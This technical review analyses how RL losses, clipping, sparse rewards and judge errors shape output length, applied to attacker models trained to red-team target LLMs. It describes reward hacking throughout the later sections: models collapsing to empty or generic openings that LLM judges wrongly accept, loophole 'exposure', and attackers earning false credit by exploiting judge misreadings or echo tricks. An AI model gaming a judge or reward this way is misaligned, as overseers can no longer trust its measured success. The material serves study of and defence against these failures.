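Most training programs update the model several times on each batch and clip the changes. GRPO clips each token separately. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, uses the ratio of the whole output's new probability to its old one. It takes the T-th root of that ratio, where T is the number of tokens, and stops the update for the entire output once the result moves too far from 1.

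In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) differentiated the loss and showed that the T-th root brings back the division by length. They then trained a vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss. Answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

The length division alone can't explain this contrast. Before the first update on a batch, all the ratios are 1 and the two methods have the same gradient, so the difference must arise in later updates on that batch. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute it to clipping. Whole-output clipping discards far more tokens than token-by-token clipping, and the limits they use are tighter for failures than for successes. With more failures discarded, successes dominate the update, and the length division gives short successes the most weight.

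They support this with training curves for length, but they don't report how often successes and failures hit the limits. When they added harder mathematics problems to the training data, answers lengthened under GSPO too, presumably because the new problems rewarded longer reasoning.

The paper's own method, LUSPO, multiplies each output's loss by its length, which cancels the division. Average answer length on validation problems rose from 2,611 tokens with GSPO to 3,940 with LUSPO for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average accuracy on four test sets rose from 37.3% to 41.3%, and the larger model's average on two years of AIME rose from 68.0% to 80.0%. Because GSPO and LUSPO clip in the same way, comparing them tests the effect of the division more directly than comparing GRPO with GSPO.

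Clipping alone can also treat outputs of different lengths unequally. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the logarithm of the whole-output probability ratio on more than 217,000 outputs. Its spread was about 0.03√T, where T is the output's length. A fixed limit on the whole ratio therefore clips long outputs more often, while GSPO's limit, which grows in proportion to T, clips short ones more often. Their method, FSPO, scales the limit with √T to keep the clipping rate roughly constant across lengths.

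The table uses their normal approximation to estimate the share of outputs outside each of three limits at several lengths. The limits are a fixed 0.51 on the log ratio, 0.002 per token for GSPO and 0.03 × √T for FSPO.

| Tokens | Fixed limit | GSPO | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 1% | 84% | 32% |
| 100 | 9% | 51% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 4% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 87% | under 1% | 32% |

Actual clipping rates would be lower, because the rule stops only updates that have already gone far enough in the desired direction. The approximation is also least reliable for very short outputs.

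Mao and colleagues observed the same patterns in training. With a fixed limit, answers eventually became extremely long and full of filler, perhaps because clipping removed the correction for long failures. With GSPO, the models were slow to lengthen their answers. On an 8-billion-parameter model, FSPO ended with an average accuracy of 49.0%, compared with 47.1% for GRPO, 46.8% for GSPO and 46.1% for the fixed limit. Loosening the fixed limit did not help. FSPO differs from GSPO both in its limit and in not dividing by length, so the comparison with the fixed limit is the most informative about clipping.

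The two accounts of GSPO can both be right. If clipping removes short outputs most often, and failures more often than successes, it mainly removes short failures, which push hardest towards greater length under a sequence mean. Checking this would require recording clipping rates for each combination of length and outcome.

### PPO with a critic

Division by length also affects PPO when the program averages the loss over an output's tokens. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) analysed the common setup in which a critic predicts the reward at every token. A setting called λ controls how far the final error, the reward minus the critic's last prediction, spreads back through the output. At the usual λ of 0.95, the error shrinks by 5% with each token it moves back, so its contributions add up to about 20 times the final error, however long the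 output is.

If the critic's other errors are small, the average advantage is therefore about

surprise / (T × (1 − λ))

For a surprise of −0.5, this gives an average of −0.1 at 100 tokens and −0.01 at 1,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long outputs after failures and short ones after successes. At λ = 1 the average no longer shrinks with length, but the critic's errors build up in long outputs and make training unstable.

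They argue from the value of the loss, which by itself doesn't push length either way. The direction of their conclusion still holds for the gradients, because dividing by T weakens the correction that each token of a long failure receives. They object to Liu, Chen and colleagues' account because a longer output has more terms in the numerator as well as a larger denominator. This objection is fair for the value of the loss, but the gradient derivation shows that the extra terms don't remove the bias.

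One experiment used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. Answers grew longer as the loss fell. This correlation is weak evidence, because the averaged loss falls automatically as answers get longer. The growth itself is stronger evidence, because the true gradient is zero when the reward is constant, so something in the procedure (or chance) must have lengthened the answers. A perfect critic would have predicted −0.5, leaving no difference between predicted and actual reward, which suggests that the effect also depends on critic error.

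On unsolvable problems, every advantage in GRPO was zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the original model remained. Fatemi and colleagues report that outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short ones incurred a smaller penalty. Their caption describes a collapse in the minimum length, however, so typical outputs may have shrunk less. An attacker's outputs could shorten in the same way when its early attacks all fail, but the cause would be the drift penalty, not the division of the reward terms by length.

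On problems that the model sometimes solved, answers became shorter as accuracy improved, with both PPO and GRPO. Further PPO training on just eight problems cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer from 6,848 tokens to 3,119 across four test sets, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Dividing the loss by length would tend to shorten successful answers, but so would an accurate reward if correct answers were already shorter than wrong ones. On one mathematics test before this training, the model's correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. Separating the two causes would require a matching run with a loss not divided by length.

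### Testing the losses on attackers

The direction of the sequence-mean bias on a fresh batch follows from the algebra, but how much it matters for an attacker depends on which lengths the attacker tries and how often each works against the target. Results from mathematics are a poor guide to this because wrong solutions are often long, whereas failed attacks might be short. In that case, the token mean would give extra weight to successes instead of failures. Results on clipping may also transfer poorly, because an attacker that writes 100 tokens is in the range where GSPO clips heavily, while most of the reasoning models wrote thousands.

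A useful test would train the same attacker against a fixed target under each of the three losses, with several random starts. It would begin with one step per batch and no drift penalty, so that clipping and the penalty could not affect the result. The step sizes would need to be matched, because the losses differ in scale. If the division matters in practice, the sequence mean should produce shorter successes and longer failures than the constant normaliser on the same behaviours. If attacks shorten equally under all three losses, the cause must be something else, such as the target's weaknesses, the judge's errors or the attacks that happened to succeed first.

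## Why early successes under a sparse reward decide length

An attacker can settle on short attacks even when its loss has no length bias, because it learns only from the attacks it has written. If short attacks are the first to work, training makes them more common, and the attacker writes fewer long ones to learn from.

### One choice, to stop or continue

Suppose an attacker has written an opening line and has one choice left. It stops with probability a, which produces a short attack, or continues and writes a long one. Short attacks succeed at rate s and long ones at rate L, so the expected reward is

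J = a s + (1 − a) L

The attacker sets a through a score θ, with a = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). A small increase in θ raises a by a(1 − a) times as much, which gives the gradient

dJ/dθ = a(1 − a)(s − L)

With a = 0.1, s = 0.05 and L = 0.01, the gradient is 0.09 × 0.04 = 0.0036, so training pushes the attacker to stop more often. If L is 0.10 instead, the gradient is −0.0045, and training pushes the attacker to continue more often.

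The direction of the update depends only on which length currently has the higher success rate, even if the other length produces more successes. When L is 0.01, 1,000 attacks include about 5 short successes and 9 long ones. But because the attacker already continues nine times in ten, each long success pushes θ down by only 0.1, while each short success pushes it up by 0.9. The net push is 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6 per 1,000 attacks, which matches the gradient.

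Long outputs can therefore become common even if they start out rare. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on a mixture of short solutions and rare long ones to the same task. One task was to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones (its parity). Reinforcement learning made responses longer and helped the models solve the task. This fits the stop-or-continue model, because a guess at parity is right only half the time, so working through the bits earns more reward on average once it is right more than half the time.

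### When an early lead lasts

The success rate of long attacks can improve with practice. Suppose a long attack works only if the attacker makes several right choices while writing it, and at first it makes each one correctly with probability q = 0.1. Long attacks then start with a success rate of 10% if they need one such choice, 1% if they need two and 0.1% if they need three. The gradient on the score behind each choice is

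(1 − a) L (1 − q)

The factor 1 − a appears because the attacker practises these choices only when it continues. The factor L appears because the attacker earns a reward only when it gets all of them right.

The table shows what happens if the attacker follows the average gradient in small steps, starting from a = 0.1, while short attacks keep succeeding 5% of the time. The last column gives the stop probability when long attacks become as successful as short ones.

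| Right choices needed | Long success rate at start | Push on stopping | Push on each right choice | Stop probability when long attacks catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.0045 | 0.081 | already ahead |
| 2 | 1% | +0.0036 | 0.0081 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.1% | +0.0044 | 0.00081 | 99.99% |

With two choices, short attacks lead only briefly, because the attacker gets better at long attacks faster than it learns to stop. With three choices, it rarely makes long attacks by the time they catch up with short ones. At Tava's batch size of 1,536 attacks, a long attack would then appear only about once every six batches, and one in twenty of those long attacks would succeed. The average gradient would eventually lead back to long attacks, but a real training run would end well before then.

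Chance also matters, because the first batch may contain no long successes. In the three-choice case, it should contain about eight short successes and between one and two long ones, but about a quarter of such batches would have no long success.

The model leaves out that a real attacker uses the same weights for every choice. Practice on short attacks may therefore improve its long ones, which would make the lead less durable, but it could also make them worse.

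### Telling the causes apart

In the three-choice case, the reward would favour long attacks if the attacker became good at them. The attacker stays with short ones because it seldom tries anything else, which is an exploration failure. Having it write only long attacks for a while could correct this. One test is to train two copies of an attacker, only one of which starts with this practice. If their attacks still differ in length at the end of training, early experience is the likely cause; if not, early successes probably did not decide the length.

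A biased objective would favour short attacks however many long ones the attacker tried. For example, developers often discount rewards in reinforcement learning, multiplying a reward by a factor γ for each step taken to reach it, so later rewards count for less. If each token is a step, a success after T tokens earns γ^T.

With γ = 0.99, a 20-token success earns a discounted reward of 0.82 and a 200-token success earns 0.13. The long attack must succeed about 6.1 times as often to earn the same average reward. In the stop-or-continue model with s = 0.05 and L = 0.10, discounting lowers the values to 0.041 and 0.013. The gradient changes from −0.0045 to about +0.0025, so training favours the short attack even though the long one succeeds twice as often. With γ = 0.999, the long attack would need only a 20% higher success rate to earn the same average reward.

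Standard GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so it does not discount in this way. Discounting also differs from PPO's λ setting, which leaves the reward unchanged.

Reward hacking can produce the same gradient as real success, since a judge error that favours short attacks also raises s. Detecting it requires checking whether the rewarded attacks worked. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a related case in which a model was trained with GRPO on a single example that rewarded bare final answers. Its average response fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 by step 58, mostly within the first 20 steps, and its accuracy on wider mathematics tests fell afterwards. The paper interprets this as reward hacking caused by a poisoned training signal. More exploration would not have solved the problem, because the short answers were earning the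 reward. But with only one training question, the model may also have memorised the answer.

### How often a group carries a signal

GRPO learns from a group only if some of its outputs succeed and others fail. If each of 16 attacks succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^16 and all succeed with probability p^16. The group therefore carries a signal with probability

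1 − (1 − p)^16 − p^16

At p = 0.042 this is about 0.50. The table applies the same formula to other success rates and group sizes.

| Success rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 4.2% | 29% | 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

At the same average success rate, fewer groups carry a signal when some behaviours are harder than others. Suppose half the behaviours never yield a success and the other half do so 8.4% of the time. The average is still 4.2%, but only 38% of groups carry a signal, close to the 39% that Tava recorded early in training. If nine tenths of behaviours succeed 1% of the time and the rest 33%, the average is still about 4.2%, but only 23% of groups carry a signal. Easy behaviours already give a signal in nearly every group, so their extra successes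 can't make up for the groups lost on hard ones. In the second example, the easiest tenth of behaviours supplies 43% of the groups that carry a signal.

A group without a signal does not distort the average update for its own behaviour. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the example of a 5% success rate and groups of eight. About 66% of these groups contribute nothing, yet the expected squared advantage is still above zero. Groups without a signal do make learning slower and more dependent on chance.

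The successes that do occur then have a large influence. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, leaving aside clipping and division by length, GRPO's update for one prompt equals

σ × (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures)

Here "gradient" means the gradient of an output's log-probability, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16, σ is 0.24 with one success and 0.5 with eight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that GRPO amplifies rare lucky answers, because a lone success has a much larger advantage than a success in an evenly split group. The update for the whole group, however, is about half as large with a lone success. The greater concern for length is that the average gradient over successes then comes from only one attack. If that attack is short, the update pushes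 the model towards stopping.

Some methods try to learn from groups in which every attempt fails. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds an imaginary successful output when calculating the advantages, which gives each real failure a negative advantage. The mathematics model trained this way solved 60.0% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 53.3% for GRPO, a difference of two problems out of 30. On a single attempt, the scores were 10.9% and 10.0%. The results are consistent with better exploration but do not show whether length played a part.

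*Recycling Failures* (2026) provides more direct evidence on length. Its method keeps the correct beginning of a failed solution and repairs the rest. With a binary reward, responses stayed relatively short under GRPO but grew quickly and then levelled off under the new method. This is consistent with ordinary training discarding useful beginnings of long solutions. But the repaired text comes from outside the model's own sampling, so the model may have learned to write longer responses from the repairs.

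### Audio answers that shrank to almost nothing

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme fall in length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about sound recordings, sampling eight responses per question. Accuracy made up 90% of the outcome reward and correct formatting the other 10%. With plain GRPO, average response length held steady briefly and then fell towards zero over 400 training steps.

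They also tried a method that adds a length penalty and scores for reasoning quality. Response length stayed stable with this method, but without the length penalty the responses grew until training became unstable. The table gives percentage accuracy on three audio tests.

| Model | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.2 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 75.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
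| With reasoning scores and length penalty | 78.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 |

Yu, Feng and colleagues describe the short answers as a shortcut that maximises the outcome reward without any reasoning. This could be an exploration failure, since the model with longer responses was more accurate. But that model also learned from the reasoning scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Plain GRPO also improved accuracy on all three tests while the answers shrank, which suggests short answers worked well.

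The reward was not especially sparse either. At a success rate of 65%, about 97% of groups of eight would give a training signal if all questions were equally hard. The result shows that a model can move to very short outputs under an outcome reward, but it is weak evidence that scarce early successes cause this.

Guessing is another possible cause, because the tests used multiple-choice questions. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* separates the success rate into correct reasoning and other routes:

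success rate = p_r + (1 − p_r) p_g

Here p_r is the chance of reaching the right answer by reasoning, and p_g is the chance of getting it some other way when reasoning fails. If a model can reason out a four-option question only 5% of the time and otherwise guesses, it succeeds about 29% of the time, and 83% of its successes are guesses. A short answer that relies only on guessing succeeds slightly less often, at 25%. Short answers would succeed more often only if reasoning lowered accuracy on some questions. This is plausible for questions that depend mainly on hearing a sound correctly, where Yu, Feng and colleagues say that extra reasoning increases the risk of hallucination.

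The training method is a less likely explanation. The penalty for drifting from the original model had a coefficient of only 0.001, so 100 nats of drift would add a penalty of only 0.1. The paper's formula does not divide by response length, but it is a simplified version that leaves out clipping, so the training software may still have divided by length. Comparing short and long answers to the same questions during training would show whether the short ones succeeded more often.

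### Easy questions under a length limit

In *DLER* (2025), Liu, Dong and colleagues shortened reasoning models' answers by giving zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. They sampled 16 answers to each mathematics question. At the start of training, nearly half the questions produced 16 zeros, mostly because every answer was too long. Later, nearly 40% produced 16 correct answers.

They argue that both kinds of group bias training towards short, easy cases. Early on, the model learns only from questions it can already solve within the limit. Later, easy questions dominate the batch, and the model settles on answers of about 2,000 tokens although it could use 4,000. To prevent this, they discarded groups whose answers all received the same reward and sampled other questions until the batch was full. With this change, answers shortened quickly at first, then gradually lengthened.

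The argument about early training follows from the group calculation. The argument about later training is less straightforward, because a group of 16 correct answers has no advantage to learn from. Such a group could still affect training because Liu, Dong and colleagues rescale advantages by subtracting the average of the whole batch after subtracting each group's average. If the batch average weights every answer equally, it is zero and nothing changes. If it weights every token equally, long failures make it negative, and subtracting it gives every answer in an all-correct group a small positive advantage. Training would then reinforce the short, easy answers, as Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest.

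The later rise in length may also be partly due to which questions remained in the batch. Answers were much shorter on questions the model always solved than on questions it always failed. Removing the easy questions late in training could therefore raise the batch's average length even if the model's answers to each question stayed the same length. Measuring length on a fixed set of questions would avoid this problem.

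The length limit explains much of the overall shortening. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), about 35% of a model's outputs initially ran past the limit, and outputs became shorter during GRPO training as the average reward rose. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) warns that adding a length penalty to GRPO can cause sudden falls in length and accuracy. But the two DLER runs had the same limit and the same clipping rule, so neither can explain the difference between them. The run that discarded uninformative groups had more useful groups in each batch, which may have helped it train further in the same number of steps.

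The 7-billion-parameter model's average answer length fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405 across five mathematics tests, while its accuracy rose slightly on every test.

For an attacker, the equivalent of the easy questions is the set of behaviours the target resists least. The attacker may apply the style that works on those behaviours to harder ones. This would shorten its attacks only if short attacks are the first to succeed on the easy behaviours.

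## Short outputs that fool the judge

A short attack can also earn an early reward because the judge wrongly accepts it, and training then reinforces the attack as it would a successful one.

### False credit and reward hacking

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. They define reward hacking as training that raises the average bias while average true quality stays level or falls.

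With a judge that says only "success" or "failure", the average reward for a style of attack is

h × t + (1 − h) × f

Here h is the share of attacks that really succeed, t is the share of successes the judge accepts, and f is its false acceptance rate, the share of failures it accepts. Suppose detailed attacks work 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of their successes and 2% of their failures. Their average reward is 0.196. If empty attacks never work but the judge accepts 30% of them, their average reward is 0.30, so training favours them. As empty attacks replace detailed ones, the measured success rate rises while the real one falls to zero.

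Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* that a single false acceptance is a judge error and doesn't prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. Reward hacking begins when training makes falsely accepted outputs more common. In an exploration failure, by contrast, the judge is right about the short attacks. Trying more varied attacks may fix an exploration failure, but if the judge is flawed, it can also uncover more errors to exploit.

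A short prompt that gets the target to carry out the assigned behaviour is a real success, and an attacker that writes more such prompts has learned something true about the target.

A target would normally answer an empty prompt with a greeting or a question, and a judge that marks this as a success wrongly credits the attacker. An empty prompt doesn't by itself make a success false, though, because a target that produced the assigned harmful content unprompted would have a serious fault. An empty reply from the target is a separate problem and may be a technical failure. Liu, Kemik and colleagues score such replies as if the target had resisted, then leave them out of training.

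A prompt that omits the assigned behaviour and gets a harmless answer is a failure. If the judge marks it as a failure, an attacker that keeps writing such prompts is exploring badly but not hacking the reward. If the judge marks it as a success, the reward is incorrect. If the answer is harmful in some other way, the target has a real fault, but a reward for the assigned behaviour is still incorrect.

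### A model that stopped after its opening words

A clear example of short outputs fooling a judge comes from question answering. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each response with a reference answer and returned a reward of 1 or 0. Training used a standard policy gradient, with four responses per question and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

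In one run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model gave the same two-word opening 94% of the time, and 13 generic openings made up 99% of its responses. None of them contained an answer, yet the judge accepted about 90%.

The judge's errors are enough to explain the collapse. Stopping after the opening scored about 0.9 on average, whereas continuing risked a wrong answer. The short responses were clearly not genuine successes. The penalty for drifting from the original model is an unlikely cause, because the drift rose sharply as the responses shortened.

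Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten responses that contained no answer. Four were either blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were generic openings in several languages. The table shows the percentage of these responses that each judge accepted across five test sets, and its highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one test set.

| Judge | Average false acceptance | Highest |
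|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with added openings | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Newer judges can have the same weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted a single symbol as the correct answer to 84.7% of 471 mathematics problems. The other accepted each of the paper's 14 test patterns on at most 1.5% of the problems.

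Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions best combined few false acceptances with accurate judgments. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. When they removed the question from the judge's instructions, the 72-billion-parameter model's false acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On a general reasoning test it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

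The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge learned from 160,000 ordinary examples of right and wrong answers, plus 20,000 model-written solutions cut to their first sentence and labelled wrong. It accepted almost none of the ten test responses, which were not in its training data. It still agreed closely with human graders, so it had not learned to reject everything. But most of the improvement probably came from the ordinary examples, because a judge trained from the same model on those alone already had an average false acceptance rate of 1.1%.

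A judge that makes few errors on a fixed set of responses may still fail during training, when a model can search for new errors. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found that GRPO runs with an ordinary judge could collapse into answers that the judge wrongly accepted, but this didn't happen after they retrained the judge.

### Which errors training finds first

A judge's error affects training only if the model produces an output that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate each pattern's "exposure", the number of false rewards to expect per step at the start of training. Exposure is the product of how often the model writes the pattern, how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and the number of responses per step.

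Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using 256 responses per step. The 14 patterns included lone symbols, single words, generic openings, unsupported claims that the answer was correct and 1,000 random characters. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses matched any of them, so even a judge that accepted every match would have given fewer than 0.03 false rewards per step. To study reward hacking within 300 steps, they first fine-tuned the model to write the patterns more often.

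Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false acceptance rate in only six runs. Further runs, each with two planted patterns, tested the product more directly. In one, the model wrote a claim of authority 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The model wrote a claim of proof only 0.59% of the time, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The claim of authority had an exposure of about 3.3, compared with about 1.4 for the claim of proof, and it spread first.

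Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, it began after roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure, or about step 140 for a pattern with an exposure of two false rewards per step. The attacker never learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation began somewhat earlier than predicted.

Exposure describes only the start of training. Once a pattern fills most of a group, its acceptance rate becomes the group's average, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can overtake it. Overtaking happened in three of the four runs where the less common pattern had the higher false acceptance rate.

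All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of early responses to hard problems, compared with more than 60% for easy ones. A false reward on a hard problem therefore produced an advantage about 2.6 times as large as one on an easy problem. An attacker facing a resistant target is in a similar position, because if only one attack in a group is accepted, it gets a large advantage whether or not it worked.

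In one check, they used the summed log-probability of each pattern's text to estimate how often the model wrote it, instead of counting. Combined with the false acceptance rate, this estimate separated exploited from unexploited patterns with a score of 0.976, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.543 when they used the average log-probability per token, which normalizes for length.

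A model rarely samples any particular long text, so a short output that fools the judge can be easier to discover than a long one. The difference is smaller when the long output has many variants that fool the judge equally well.

Zhao and colleagues' model found its loophole without planted examples, perhaps because it already began many solutions with such openings and only had to learn to stop there.

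### Loopholes that lengthen outputs

Wang and colleagues show that judges can also reward extra text. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a well-wishing tone, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. They used the score without the bonus to measure true quality.

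Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. The table shows the training step at which it began. The last column gives an odds ratio for the first 60 steps, where a value above 1 means that the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
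| Following instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health questions | Well-wishing tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

Within each task, hacking began sooner when the feature correlated with good responses. A plausible explanation is that training on real quality makes such a feature more common before the model exploits the bonus itself, though there were only three runs per task. By the same reasoning, an attacker would find a judge's bias towards short attacks sooner if short attacks also worked better. It would then be hard to tell real successes from false ones by length alone.

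None of the four features requires a shorter response, and most involve adding something. In the instruction-following run that rewarded certain words, several automated monitors attributed the hacking at least partly to longer answers. The hacking could also substantially lower performance. On a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

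Extra length can also help a model argue a judge into a wrong verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind describe models that learned mathematics from a language-model judge. In every setup they tried, a model trained directly on the judge's rewards learned to exploit its errors. They then trained a second model to criticise the first one's solutions, and this critic tried to sway the judge with bold text, capital letters and exaggerated claims. In preliminary runs, accuracy collapsed unless they limited the length of the critic's visible output.

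Brevity is therefore one of several ways to exploit a judge. Training favors short outputs when the judge accepts responses with almost no content, because such responses are easy to find and omit work that could be wrong. When the judge rewards praise, repetition or forceful argument, the same kind of training can make outputs longer.

### When the judge reads the target's answer

Because an attacker's judge normally scores the target's answer, an empty or generic prompt earns false credit only if the judge misjudges that answer. For a given attack, the chance of false credit is

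sum over possible answers of P(answer | attack) × P(judge wrongly accepts the answer)

Suppose 1% of the attacks in a batch of 1,536, or about 15, are empty, and the target always gives them a harmless reply. If the judge wrongly accepts 30% of these replies, empty attacks earn between four and five false rewards per batch. When the average attack succeeds only 4.2% of the time, as in Tava's early updates, that 30% rate means training will make empty attacks more common. If the judge accepts only 2% of the replies, empty attacks do worse than average and training will tend to remove them. The judge therefore needs an especially low error rate early on, when real successes are rare.

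The false acceptance rates from mathematics can't provide these numbers, because those judges compared a response with a known answer. An attacker's judge usually has to decide whether the target's reply fits a description of harmful behaviour, and the attacker could benefit from that judge's errors in several ways.

**The judge may misread the target's reply**, for example by scoring a refusal as a success. Liu, Kemik and colleagues list this as a possible cause of false wins but do not measure how often it happens. The question-answering experiments show that models can learn to exploit such misreadings when the judge reads the models' own text. This is only indirect evidence about attackers, which would have to learn which prompts make the target produce replies that the judge misreads.

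**The judge can give credit for the attacker's own words when the target merely repeats or reworks harmful text from the prompt.** To prevent this kind of reward hacking, Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask the target only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Their use of this filter doesn't show how common the problem was.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) provides direct evidence that an attacker can learn something similar. Its attacker chose both the text the target was supposed to produce and the prompt around it. It learned to repeat the text many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. This earned the reward without solving the intended problem, though the loophole favoured repetition over brevity.

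An attacker can also get false credit for omitting text when the system under test reads the attack directly. Liu, Kemik and colleagues trained attackers against a detector of personal data. Each attack had to contain a particular piece of data in a form that the detector would miss. If the attacker leaves the data out, or outputs nothing at all, the detector correctly finds nothing, but the attack looks like a successful evasion.

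Their training reward therefore gives no credit unless the data is present. This is hard to check because the attacker may disguise the data. On 800 queries about attacker-written texts, an older language-model checker wrongly reported the data as present in 13.5% of the cases where it was absent. Three newer methods did so in 2.5% to 5.0% of cases, although one of them also missed the data in 19% of the cases where it was present.

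**The judge doesn't check the answer against the assigned behaviour.** The best evidence of false credit in attacker training comes from Liu, Kemik and colleagues, who trained an attacker against the safeguards of a financial-services system, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. They picked out 274 credited successes in which the judge's explanation suggested that the target had done something other than the assigned behaviour. One author reviewed all 274 and found that each had missed the assigned goal.

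This figure covers only cases selected for being suspicious, so it isn't an error rate for attacks in general. It also doesn't show that the attacker learned to seek this kind of credit. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against that possibility by giving almost no reward to prompts that depart from the assigned objective.

TypeSafe Jev, a separate model trained to make such decisions, rejected 223 of the 274 false successes (81%). Jev was also stricter than Opus on a broader set of recorded attacks, though less so. It rejected about a third of the successes Opus had credited there, some of which may also have been false.

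Liu, Kemik and colleagues use a sequence-mean loss, which favours short successes, including false ones. They do not report the lengths of the 274 attacks, so it is unclear whether short attacks were more likely to earn credit for the wrong behaviour.

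## How attack length changes in trained attackers

Tava reports average attack length for six training runs, and attacks became longer in all six. These runs are the best direct evidence against a general drift towards short attacks, but they all used a loss that favours no particular length. Two other papers describe attacker training in similar detail but do not report a trend in length.

### The 2022 attacker

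Later papers criticise the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 for writing repetitive attacks, not short ones. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the low diversity of its prompts and explains that once an attacker finds a few patterns that earn high rewards, it keeps using them instead of exploring. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) cites it for mode collapse, in which a trained model produces only a few kinds of output.

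Some experiments give attackers little room to change length. RedRFT, a benchmark that compares five ways of training attackers, limits each attack to ten tokens, partly to save memory. Its attacker and target are both GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Attacks in this benchmark are short regardless of the training method, so their short length is not evidence of length bias.

### Three runs in which attacks grew

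The fullest record of attack length comes from Tava's *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, which trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker three times from different random starts. Tava used groups of 16, a binary reward and a constant-normaliser loss that divided by 300. In each of a run's 12 rounds, Tava updated the attacker twice, then updated the target once to teach it to refuse attacks that had worked.

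After each of its updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 behaviours it had not trained on. Tava scored these attacks against the original target so a stronger target would not hide the attacker's progress. The table compares the untrained attacker with the attacker after its 24th update.

| Run | Average length in characters | Behaviours on which the first attack succeeded | Diversity relative to the start |
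|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 → 410 | 4% → 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 222 → 258 | 0% → 58% | 60% |
| 3 | 209 → 431 | 0% → 81% | 62% |

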